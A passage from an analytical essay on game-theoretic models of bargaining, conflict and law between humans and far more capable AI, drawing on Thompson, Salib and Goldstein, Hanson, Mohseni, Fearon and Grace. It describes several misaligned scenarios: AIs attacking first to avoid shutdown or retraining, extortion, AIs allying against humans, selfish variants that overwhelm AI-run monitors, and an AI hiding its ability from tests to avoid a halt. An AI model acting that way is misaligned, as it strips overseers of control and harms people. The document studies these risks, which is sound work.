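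The last case is a single encounter, so the ASI has no stake in what humans produce later. Thompson adapts it from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first. If they produce a surplus, the ASI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on, which is not worth stealing. An ASI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from trade, I is what it gets by ignoring the humans, and β measures its patience over the wait for delivery. If E is 10 and I is 6, β must be at least 0.6, but this threshold rises to 0.95 if the ASI finds a better use for its time and I increases to 9.5.

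| What restrains the ASI | Condition for restraint | Humans if it holds | Humans if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punishing costs humans less than the theft | Full gains from trade | Total theft |
| Exit to a rival | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Partial loss every period | Total theft once, then a smaller loss under the rival |
| Monopolist's stake | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Partial loss every period | Total theft every period |
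| Trade on credit | β ≥ I/E | Full gains from trade | Subsistence, left alone |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse with each case, but the payoffs only partly follow this order. Humans do lose when sanctions fail and skimming replaces trade. Losing the exit option makes no further difference if the ASI is patient, but a large difference if it is impatient. In the credit case, however, humans again get the full gains from trade, and even if the ASI ignores them, Thompson ranks their payoff above being taxed. This is because humans have no choices in the third case but can decide how much to produce in the fourth. An ASI that could force people to work would not need to pay them in advance. Thompson treats slavery as a form of the monopolist's stake, in which the owner keeps workers fed and healthy because they produce more that way.

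Thompson also considers an ASI that wants nothing humans have but harms them as a side effect of its projects, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. But if it wants nothing they have, it is hard to see what they could pay with.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a legal proposal by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from similar economics and argues that current law pushes humans and capable AIs towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property, so an owner who finds it has the wrong goals will switch it off or retrain it, and an AI that foresees this has reason to attack first. In the paper's model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. The model is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack.

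Giving AIs a right not to be deleted does not reliably help, because whatever AIs gain from it, humans lose. An AI that submits to working for humans must get more than 1,000, or it would rather attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI to its own projects. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to divide. There is enough if a lone attacker's payoff is 5,000, but if it is 3,999, no version of the right works. Humans might also withdraw the right later, particularly if they saw the AI growing stronger.

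Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than a successful attack. The prospect of this trade turns the game into a stag hunt, with peace as the better outcome. Passing a law that grants these rights would also help show the AIs that humans intend to keep the peace.

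The figure of 1,667 exchanges doesn't account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but if the parties are impatient enough, no number of exchanges would suffice. If each exchange is worth δ times the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Trade could meet that condition with millions of exchanges a day, but probably not with a few large deals a year. The model also assumes an attacker gains the same 5,000 however long trade has gone on, although trade makes the victim richer and so a better target.

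The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace, and a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. These results give some support to the claim for parties of similar ability, but neither study involved a group that could do everything the other did at a fraction of the cost.

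For wider gaps, the proposal also depends on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars of billing, so she pays an accountant 300 dollars instead. She hires help because her time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so its limit is more likely to be chips or energy. If chips are scarce, humans are useful because they can maintain servers without running on chips themselves. If energy is scarce, every human uses energy the AI wants for itself, and it does better to let them starve. Greater capability could shift the limit in either direction. An AI that built fusion reactors might then be short of chips instead of energy.

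Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into those that humans can reliably control, those that could win or lose a conflict with humans, and those that could defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss. They limit their argument to the middle group, the only one for which they think rights matter. If the first candidates for rights belong to the strongest group, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect the middle group to span a wide range of abilities, because even an AI far more intelligent than people might lose valuable resources in a war, or might gain more from other work than from maintaining its own servers.

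They add that peace depends on how human capabilities compare with those of AIs. It can last if humans become better at imposing penalties as fast as AIs become better at avoiding them. They therefore claim that the argument holds at any level of capability, but admit that it fails once the gap grows wide enough. To limit the gap, they would forbid AIs to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and have humans invest in defenses. Even an unreliable off-switch would make an attack riskier. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law, which balances rights against one another and requires due process, would allow humans to shut down an AI that had rights.

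These limits would need to be permanent. Suppose both sides knew the date on which an AI would become strong enough to attack safely. Humans would do better to attack just before that date, the AI to attack before the humans did, and by backward induction trade would never begin. Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning, but peace still depends on both sides expecting trade to continue for a long time.

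### Law among the strong

The economist Robin Hanson offers an argument that does not depend on humans being useful. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little labor to sell, and they care less about whether the locals share their values than whether the locals respect property. If the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings.

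A majority today could rob everyone over 100 without losing any important workers. Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that this does not happen because organizing the theft would take considerable resources and everyone who took part would have to worry about being robbed next. Compassion may also protect the old, and AIs might lack it. The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that the safety of the old is therefore weak evidence for the power of law, and that a better test is how law treats groups most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post suggests, without close study, that law usually leaves even these groups much better off than they would be without it.

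Fear of being the next to have their wealth seized can strongly restrain the strong, even when the weak own very little. Suppose ten AIs each own 9.9 percent of all wealth and humans own the remaining 1 percent. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each ends up with 10 percent. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth loses if the precedent adds more than 1 percentage point to its chance of later losing everything. If humans owned only 0.1 percent, that threshold would be about 0.1 percentage points. Both thresholds stay the same if everyone becomes a thousand times richer. The argument therefore holds at higher levels of capability and across wider gaps, provided that the strong still have reason to fear one another.

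In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the computer engineer Wei Dai questions that condition. AIs might combine their utility functions and merge into a single agent, so they would need no law to keep the peace among themselves. Preserving human legal institutions for their benefit would then be futile. If only highly capable agents can merge, Hanson's argument does depend on the agents' level, because it could hold for ten AIs slightly stronger than humans and fail for ten that are much stronger. Dai adds that an AI designed to let humans shut it down could not easily merge with one that refused shutdown, so the safer AI might be left out as well.

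To merge, the AIs must build a joint successor that each can trust, which requires solving the alignment problem. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes that superintelligent AIs would solve it. They could then check that the successor gave each of their goals the agreed weight. Humans could not check this, so they could not safely join the deal.

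The essay's main argument, however, does not depend on a merger. In its example, a tribe caught between two colonizing nations that hate each other offers to help one against the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other better. When they meet, they learn what the tribe is planning, use its offer to win concessions from each other, and find a bargain that suits them both better. The tribe loses because it is not there to improve its offer. The same could happen to humans who try to play AIs off against one another.

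A commenter replies that AIs with different goals are rivals too, and that those partly aligned with humans could form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. This requires some AIs to be partly aligned and strong enough to matter. Real tribes also had more of a chance than the tribe in the story. Britain and France both armed native allies against each other in North America, though these alliances did not protect the native peoples for long.

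### When a shared legal order is the cheaper one

AIs that wanted peace among themselves could share a legal order with humans or set up one that excluded them. They would do better with the shared order if excluding humans would make their own property less safe. Exclusion is more likely to have that effect when there are many strong agents, because a million AIs that together held half of all power would find it harder to conspire than three AIs with the same total share.

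*Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that if there is a clear line between humans and AIs, robbing humans would look like a special case, and no AI would fear being robbed next. In a world with many kinds of AIs, and mixtures of human and machine, there would be no obvious place for the robbery to stop. Hanson similarly recommends, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that humans and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's safeguards conflict with this advice, because a law that lets humans but not AIs have children, privacy and the freedom to improve themselves draws such a line.

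Debts and contracts between the two groups can increase the losses from exclusion, but they deter it only if the people who bear those losses can prevent it. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and kept the property it seized. Anyone who had lent to an arrested merchant lost the money, so foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. Portugal lost heavily, but the Inquisition did not, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

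Human institutions already exist, but the effort of replacing them would do little to deter a patient AI. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit a year forever by leaving humans their property. At a yearly discount factor δ of 0.99, those units are worth 100 today, and at 0.999 they are worth 1,000. If setting up a new order took 500 units once, the less patient AI would keep the old order and the more patient one would replace it. Unlike that one-time loss, a lasting danger from other strong agents would also reduce the value of the new order in every later year.

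## The argument that the weaker side loses its leverage as the gap widens

### Hume's powerless creatures

In most of Thompson's cases, the ASI holds back because it wants what humans produce or fears a penalty. In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a weaker side that could impose no penalty. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker, in body and mind, that they can never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it, and compassion would be the only check on what people did to them.

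Hume reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone. Shipwreck survivors may take whatever will save them, because respecting property no longer keeps anyone safe. When one side is powerless, the strong gain nothing from rules that restrain them, so Hume expected no such rules to arise. *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as limiting true society, and with it the duties of justice, to rough equals.

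Thomas Hobbes had argued a century earlier that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, through a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger (*Leviathan*, 1651, part 1, *Of Man*). His view of a being with irresistible power is close to Hume's. In part 2, *Of Common-Wealth*, such a being rules everyone else by nature, without needing their agreement.

Both arguments concern relative strength. Two ASIs that could destroy each other would have as much use for justice as two people do, while a weak ASI that met a far stronger one would be like Hume's creatures. If Hume is right, the same reasoning can therefore hold at every level of intelligence, but it fails when the gap is so wide that the weaker side can no longer hurt the stronger.

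Hume's own examples suggest that people can misjudge such gaps. He thought animals were plainly in the creatures' position, but that Europeans had only imagined themselves to be that far above Native Americans, and had then stopped treating them with justice or even humanity. Men in many nations had denied women all property, yet women commonly won a share of rights without matching men's physical strength. The weaker side may thus have leverage that a comparison of strength leaves out, but if it has none, compassion may not protect it either.

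### A model of humans and a stronger AI

The ability to do harm or the kindness of the strong could have protected Hume's creatures. Mohseni adds a third protection, the stronger side's need for the weaker side, and builds a model to work out how much each protects humans against a capable AI.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Welfare rises with x, but more slowly as x grows. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach their old welfare with a smaller share. If s is 4, they need a share of 0.25, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

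Capability (κ) is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. Independence (θ) is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human help, from 0 (it can do nothing alone) to 1 (it gains nothing from humans). To get human help, the AI must leave humans at least enough to sustain their work, institutions and infrastructure. Alignment (α) is the weight the AI puts on human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. The model also includes what each side would lose in a conflict and a measure of bargaining power that covers advantages such as patience and speed.

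Mohseni calls a relationship mutualistic, a term from biology, if both sides do better in it than they would without each other. For humans, this means doing better than before AI. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is the welfare they would have without a deal. Suppose a breakdown would halve humans' former welfare of 0.63, making their disagreement point about 0.32. Both sides prefer a peaceful deal that gives humans 0.40 to a breakdown, but it leaves humans well below where they started. Similarly, a shopkeeper who pays a protection racket is better off than if the shop were burned down, but worse off than before the racketeers came.

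### Why capability cancels out

An AI that cares nothing for humans, with a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.6, would produce 6 units of what it wants if it worked alone with all the resources. If it gives humans a share x in return for their help, it produces 10(1 − x), which is more than 6 as long as x is below 0.4. With s at 4, humans need a share above 0.25 to be better off than before AI. Any share between 0.25 and 0.4 therefore benefits both sides.

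If the AI becomes a hundred times as capable, it would produce 600 units alone and keep 1,000(1 − x) with human help. It still gains from any deal that gives humans a share x below 0.4, so the range of acceptable deals has not changed. In general, the AI gains when κ(1 − x) > κθ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ. Because κ cancels, the range stays exactly the same however wide the capability gap becomes, just as it does when an agent becomes ten times as productive in both agreement and conflict.

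The result does not hold when the AI's independence, θ, rises. At θ = 0.8, an AI with a capability of 10 would produce 8 units alone, but only 7.5 if it gave humans the quarter of the resources they need. With human productivity at 4, exchange can keep humans above their old welfare only while θ is below 0.75, provided that sustaining human work takes no more than a quarter of the resources.

Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable, with AI learning to do all human work and robots taking over the supply chain for chips. But capability can increase without independence. A chess program can beat every human and still depend on people for its electricity. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI might become vastly more capable without ever becoming fully independent. The best evidence about human leverage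 would therefore be how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people, which tests of AI's abilities do not measure.

Even a very dependent AI may not leave humans better off, because it could set the terms. Suppose the AI is fully dependent on humans (θ = 0), humans need a share of 0.05 to keep working, and a breakdown would again leave them with half their former welfare. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer a share of about 0.095, which is just enough to leave humans no worse off than a breakdown would. Mohseni also follows one illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. With human productivity at 3, exchange could in principle work until independence reached 0.67, but humans fall below their old welfare when it reaches about 0.34.

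Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the supplier gets no more than its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing the AI depends on. This group stays above its old welfare, without any care from the AI, until independence passes 0.92. When independence is 0.5, everyone else needs an alignment (α) of 0.81 to do the same, though this difference comes from assuming that they have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If AI remains a tool, the same model describes the people who control it, and α becomes their care for everyone else.

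Humans may also be able to damage what the AI has if bargaining fails. Let γ be this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will then accept human shares up to 1 − θ + γ, where γ adds to the leverage humans have from being needed. Capability now matters again, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output. If humans could destroy 5 units of output, γ would be 0.5 at a capability of 10 but only 0.05 at 100. Against a fully independent AI, humans who need a share of 0.25 could secure it through this threat only while capability was below 20. The result would be a truce rather than a mutualism, since the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

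If the damage humans could do grew as fast as the AI's output, γ would stay the same. Humans would lose this leverage only if the gap widened, as with Hume's creatures.

### How much the AI would have to care

A fully independent AI that has nothing to fear from humans gives up some of its own goal with every unit of resources it leaves them, so it will leave them enough only if it values their welfare. At a capability of 10, giving humans a quarter of the resources means giving up 2.5 units of the AI's own goal for 0.63 units of human welfare. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63α is greater than 2.5(1 − α), so α, the weight it places on human welfare, must be above about 0.80. At a capability of 100, the AI gives up 25 units, and α must be above about 0.98.

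These are lower bounds, whatever the two sides' bargaining power. An AI that can dictate the terms stops giving humans resources once it would value the next unit just as much elsewhere, so it has to care somewhat more before it gives them the full quarter.

| Capability | Lower bound on alignment | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
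| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

A figure such as 0.80 means little alone, because it depends on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal. The rise towards 1 occurs whatever the units, as long as they stay fixed, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. In every row of the table, the AI gives up a quarter of what it could achieve, so the required alignment rises only if losing that quarter matters more to a more capable AI.

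For a paperclip maximizer that values every paperclip equally, a quarter share matters more as its capability grows, because that share is 2.5 paperclips at a capability of 10 and 25 at a capability of 100. The premise is that the value of another unit of resources to the AI grows without limit, relative to its value to humans when they hold the share that restores their old welfare. This is a stronger condition than more resources always being useful for the AI's goal. The usual arguments that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources support only part of the premise, and Mohseni assumes the rest.

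Diminishing returns do not necessarily make the premise false. If the AI's output grew with the square root of its resources, greater capability would still multiply the value of the last unit it used. At a capability of 10, the alignment needed by an AI that dictates terms would fall only from 0.872 to about 0.80, and at 100 it would fall from 0.985 to about 0.98. The premise does fail for an AI that cares about how much it achieves as a fraction of what is achievable, or one that wants to run a single factory and has no use for more resources. For the first kind of AI, the lower bound would stay at 0.283 at any capability.

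Mohseni tested how much the premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters, once with the premise and once without it. With the premise, about 42 percent of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. Without it, none required even 0.9. Exchange alone kept humans above their old welfare in 37 percent of cases either way, as expected if capability cancels out. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters and are not probabilities, but the comparison shows that the demand for near-perfect alignment comes from the premise. The claim that humans need some alignment once they have lost all leverage doesn't depend on that premise.

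People may want the ability to correct the AI as well as resources. An AI with a modest goal could easily feed and house everyone, but would still lose something each time humans overruled it. In an extension of the model, the alignment it needs to accept correction depends on how much people value control and how likely they are to use it. If control makes up half of their welfare, and the AI expects to achieve all of its goal if nobody interferes, it needs an alignment of 0.5 when humans would correct it half the time and 0.67 when they would always do so. More effective oversight requires an AI that cares more about people, but this requirement does not grow with the AI's capability.

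An AI may also care about a proxy for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, instead of welfare itself. If half the weight it puts on this proxy tracks actual welfare and the other half goes to something constant, an alignment of 0.80 has the effect of 0.67, which is no longer enough at a capability of 10.

Even AIs that care enough about humans to leave them resources may not stay in the majority. Suppose an AI has many variants, each of which spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Variants that leave humans a quarter of their resources then grow more slowly than variants that leave nothing, unless the selfish variants expect to lose at least a quarter of theirs in sanctions. If monitors detect 60 percent of selfish variants and take half of what each has, the expected loss is 30 percent, so the selfish variants do not outgrow the aligned ones. But if the monitors are drawn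 from the AI population, detection gets worse as selfish variants spread, and once these exceed a sixth of the population they take over. This result assumes that variants spread by keeping resources. Developers could break that link by choosing which models to copy. Mohseni counts their choices as a sanction, so the result is an argument against letting AIs make those choices.

### Comparative advantage and cheap humans

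The economics writer Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage may keep most humans in well-paid work, because the supply of AI will be limited. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to what the AI can produce. For trade to keep humans better off than before, they must add more than the share of resources they need. If human help raises the AI's output from 95 to 100, the AI will give up at most 5 percent of the resources for it, so humans who need 25 percent to live as well as before cannot get it through trade.

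The standard case for comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps its own land and tools if it refuses to trade, so neither side can lose by trading. In Mohseni's model, the AI instead compares a world in which humans have part of the resources with one in which it has them all. Comparative advantage does not explain why the AI should respect human ownership. Competition among AIs for human partners does not solve this, because no AI will bid more than human help is worth to it. Competing AIs would raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which falls to zero as they become independent.

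A more promising reply is that growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support humans. If human productivity rose from 4 to 40, people would need only 2.5 percent of resources to live as well as before AI, and exchange could support them until independence reached 0.975. Exchange would still fail at full independence, because giving humans even a tiny share would be a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. But growth would help if the AI cared a little. If human productivity rose tenfold while capability went from 10 to 100, the lower bound on alignment would stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98.

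This makes the ratio of the two growth rates crucial. Mohseni doubts that human productivity can keep up, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only so far. An open-ended goal has no comparable limit. Still, the model measures success by whether people are as well off as before AI, and they might reach that standard with a very small part of an economy that extended beyond Earth. Whether the AI would care about losing that part depends again on the premise that its goals are insatiable.

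### An AI that leaves humans alone

Matthew Barnett's forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) recommends giving AIs legal rights, on much the same grounds as Salib and Goldstein. In the comments, Barnett adds that as human labor becomes less important, harming humans becomes easier for AIs but less useful to them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in the way of anybody's plans, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

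People often harm wild animals simply by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons why humans would fare better than animals. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, they might enhance their own abilities, and AIs might adopt a norm that amounts to vertical reciprocity.

Mohseni accepts that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, failed bargaining leaves them no worse off than before AI, even though the relationship no longer benefits both sides. But an AI could make humans worse off without being hostile, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Hunter-gatherers once lived on much of the world's best farmland, and lost it mostly because other people wanted it.

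A commenter on Barnett's post argues that bargaining with a much stronger AI would turn into extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if humans doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer this deal to a pandemic, but the same AI or another one could demand more five minutes later. As war became less risky for the AIs and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much new wealth that such deals would probably leave humans better off than if AIs had never existed, and that people could expect a comfortable retirement. Mohseni's distinction between the disagreement point and life before AI is relevant to this reply, because new wealth makes a deal possible in which everyone gains, but bargaining does not guarantee humans any of that wealth.

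Hanson's hope that law among the AIs would protect human property is harder to answer using the model. Mohseni replies that if laws still bind an AI after humans have lost their leverage, they must be enforced either by another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or by a constraint built into the first AI. But another AI might protect human property only because it fears for its own. In the model, this enforcement would count as a cost of conflict for an AI that attacks humans. That cost could grow as fast as the AIs' capability, unlike the damage humans could do themselves. Mohseni's reply is therefore much stronger when a single AI dominates, or a group acts as one, than when AIs still threaten one another.

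### Lasting partnerships between unequals

In nature, some very unequal partners have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, live inside much larger hosts, and humans have kept domesticated animals for thousands of years. Mohseni argues that these partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction.

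When the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker one, the weaker one may disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the work it had needed the mitochondrion for. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Partners that survive because the stronger side controls their reproduction survive on that side's terms. Most of a mitochondrion's genes have moved into the host's nucleus, which gave the host control. People who hope that mutual need will preserve human independence presumably want to avoid this sort of partnership, since humans would be in the position of the domesticated animal.

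These cases support the view that dependence matters more than size or intelligence. They are less useful as forecasts, because horses could not foresee the tractor or delay it. Humans may still be able to bargain or stop AI development before they lose their leverage.

### Promises from a rising power

The obvious bargain is for the AI to promise now that it will treat humans well later. Such a promise may be worthless, for a reason James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a study of why states fight when both would gain from a peaceful deal. In his model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. Each time, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

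Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its higher chance from the next period on. Let c be the harm war does to the declining state, and let δ measure patience, as in Thompson's cases. The declining state attacks at once if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)².

Suppose p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.8, δ is 0.9, and each side loses 1 by fighting a war. Attacking now is worth 6 to the declining state, which has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10 but loses 1 by fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the current period, and the rising state will demand 0.9 in every period after that, so waiting is worth at most 1.9. Both sides would prefer to split everything 70–30 forever, which gives the declining state 7 and the rising state 3, instead of the 6 and 2 they expect from war. But once the rising state is stronger, it can get far more than 3 by demanding more. Both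 sides can foresee this, so a promise to keep the 70–30 split isn't credible, and the declining state attacks.

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack. Neither side misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

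Fearon's inequality does not depend on how intelligent the two sides are, so the problem is the same at every level of intelligence. An ASI that saw another AI about to overtake it would have the same reason to attack. The problem also arises from a change in the gap, not its size. If p₂ equals p₁, the left side of the inequality is negative and the declining state never attacks, however weak it is, so a wide but stable gap can be more peaceful than a narrow one that is growing quickly.

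Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) applies this model to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. AI capabilities rise with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may learn to improve themselves. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to adjust the terms. Some possible compromises would themselves shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it can then ask for more, and an AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation.

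Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side has a 50 percent chance of victory, each expects fighting to leave it with 40 percent of the original total, and many ways of dividing the resources are better for both than war. But if humans think they have an 80 percent chance and the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance, they expect 64 and 56 percent, which add up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. Such errors are plausible because nobody has fought a war of this kind, and AI test scores do not translate into chances of victory. A war might also be hard to contain. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or civilians because both sides have them, but AIs may have neither.

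Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and a role for AIs in democratic institutions. The analysis excludes AIs dramatically stronger than humans, because models of war do not apply to conflicts as one-sided as a person stepping on an anthill. As the gap widens toward that point, the stronger side loses less by fighting. The danger of preventive war is therefore greatest while humans can still win but expect to lose that ability soon.

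Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising side wants peace, because peace lets it keep growing. On this view, an AI that was gaining on humans would be patient, and humans would be more likely to attack. Goldstein adds that an AI that expected humans to attack might strike first.

A rising power can sometimes make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways the United States could reassure other countries if it developed AI powerful enough to overrun them. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that its AI systems must follow. But training methods sometimes fail to produce the behavior a specification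 describes, so such a promise is only as reliable as the developers' ability to align their AI.

### When humans would stop

Mohseni adds a second period to the earlier model to include the problem of a rising power. In the first period, humans and the AI reach an agreement. Humans can then preserve that agreement by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again once the AI is more capable and independent. Humans halt the transition whenever they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level.

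Halting can leave both sides worse off than necessary, because a more capable AI could produce enough for everyone to gain. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to a division of the gains. But the commitment would have to remain enforceable against an agent that might eventually outthink its enforcers. The terms would also depend on each side's bargaining power when they were agreed, so humans would do best to settle them while they could still halt.

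Moderate care for humans can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and the second period has 1,681 possible outcomes that differ in independence and bargaining power. If the AI cares nothing for humans, 65 percent of these cases end in a halt even though another outcome would have been better for both sides. This share rises to 86 percent when the AI's alignment, or care for humans, is 0.8, then falls to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero from 0.998. The share rises at first because a weak AI that cares moderately gives humans all the resources in the first period. Humans then have more to lose, and the same degree of care would have much less effect on an AI fifty times as capable.

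The example assumes that humans can halt without losing anything and know what the next period will bring. If halting were difficult or meant losing something, they would do it less often and accept worse terms. They would also need to know how capable the AI was, and the threat of a halt gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to a highly capable AI, and tests would detect concealment 30 percent of the time. The AI gains by pretending to be weaker if it loses less than 7 by keeping up the pretense. An aligned AI has this incentive as well as a misaligned one, since humans would halt either if they knew only that it was highly capable. In the model's equilibrium, when highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans still trust a low test score, all of these AIs hide their ability, and humans let the transition continue when they would have stopped it had they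 known.

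## The argument that a wide gap ends mutual understanding

An AI can hide its ability only if humans cannot judge that ability themselves. Some writers expect this problem to grow as the gap in intelligence widens, until humans and AI have a different kind of relationship. To cooperate, each side has to tell the other what it wants, predict what the other will do, or check that the other will keep its word. Without these abilities, the weaker side may be unable to use whatever leverage it has.

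### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. They usually mean that ants are too weak to have anything people could not simply take. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes that explanation. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, carry glue to cracks or keep other insects off crops, and nobody can force them to do it. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor for about $5. Even a colony with no useful skills could agree to leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden.

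According to Grace, this trade does not happen because people cannot tell ants what they want or offer to pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity to keep a commitment for even five minutes. An AI could talk to humans, so communication would not be an obstacle.

One objection is that an AI's concepts might be as far beyond humans as human concepts are beyond ants. Grace replies that trade needs very few shared concepts, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful offer to an ant. Evidence for this comes from a temple in Bali, where monkeys steal tourists' belongings and return them for food, although they understand almost nothing else about tourists.

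If Grace is right, meeting the threshold for communication depends on the weaker side's abilities, not on the size of the gap. A creature that can understand a conditional offer, remember it and act on it, as humans have long been able to do, stays above the threshold however intelligent the other side becomes.

Passing it may not help humans much, however. Grace concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything humans can. Humans would then have little to offer except to get out of the way. Trades with ants are also easy to check, because the ants can tell whether the honey is on the plate. A colony that worked all summer in return for honey in the winter would have to judge whether people keep their promises, which would require understanding people much better. Most of the bargains that matter between humans and an ASI also depend on judging whether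 promises will be kept, so the gap may matter there.

### Predicting success without predicting moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they could predict that it would usually win. As an agent becomes more capable, observers grow less sure of its actions and more sure of the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence.

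Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, illustrates this with a second chess player. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and the second player picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. A surprising move from the random player is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue probably means that you missed something and your position is worse than you thought.

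Predicting results is enough for some strategic reasoning. In the zinc game, humans who would not punish a theft can predict that the ASI will steal without knowing how it would do so. But people who know that an AI wants paperclips can predict only that it will keep a promise if that is the best way to get paperclips, and they cannot rule out that it will find a better way.

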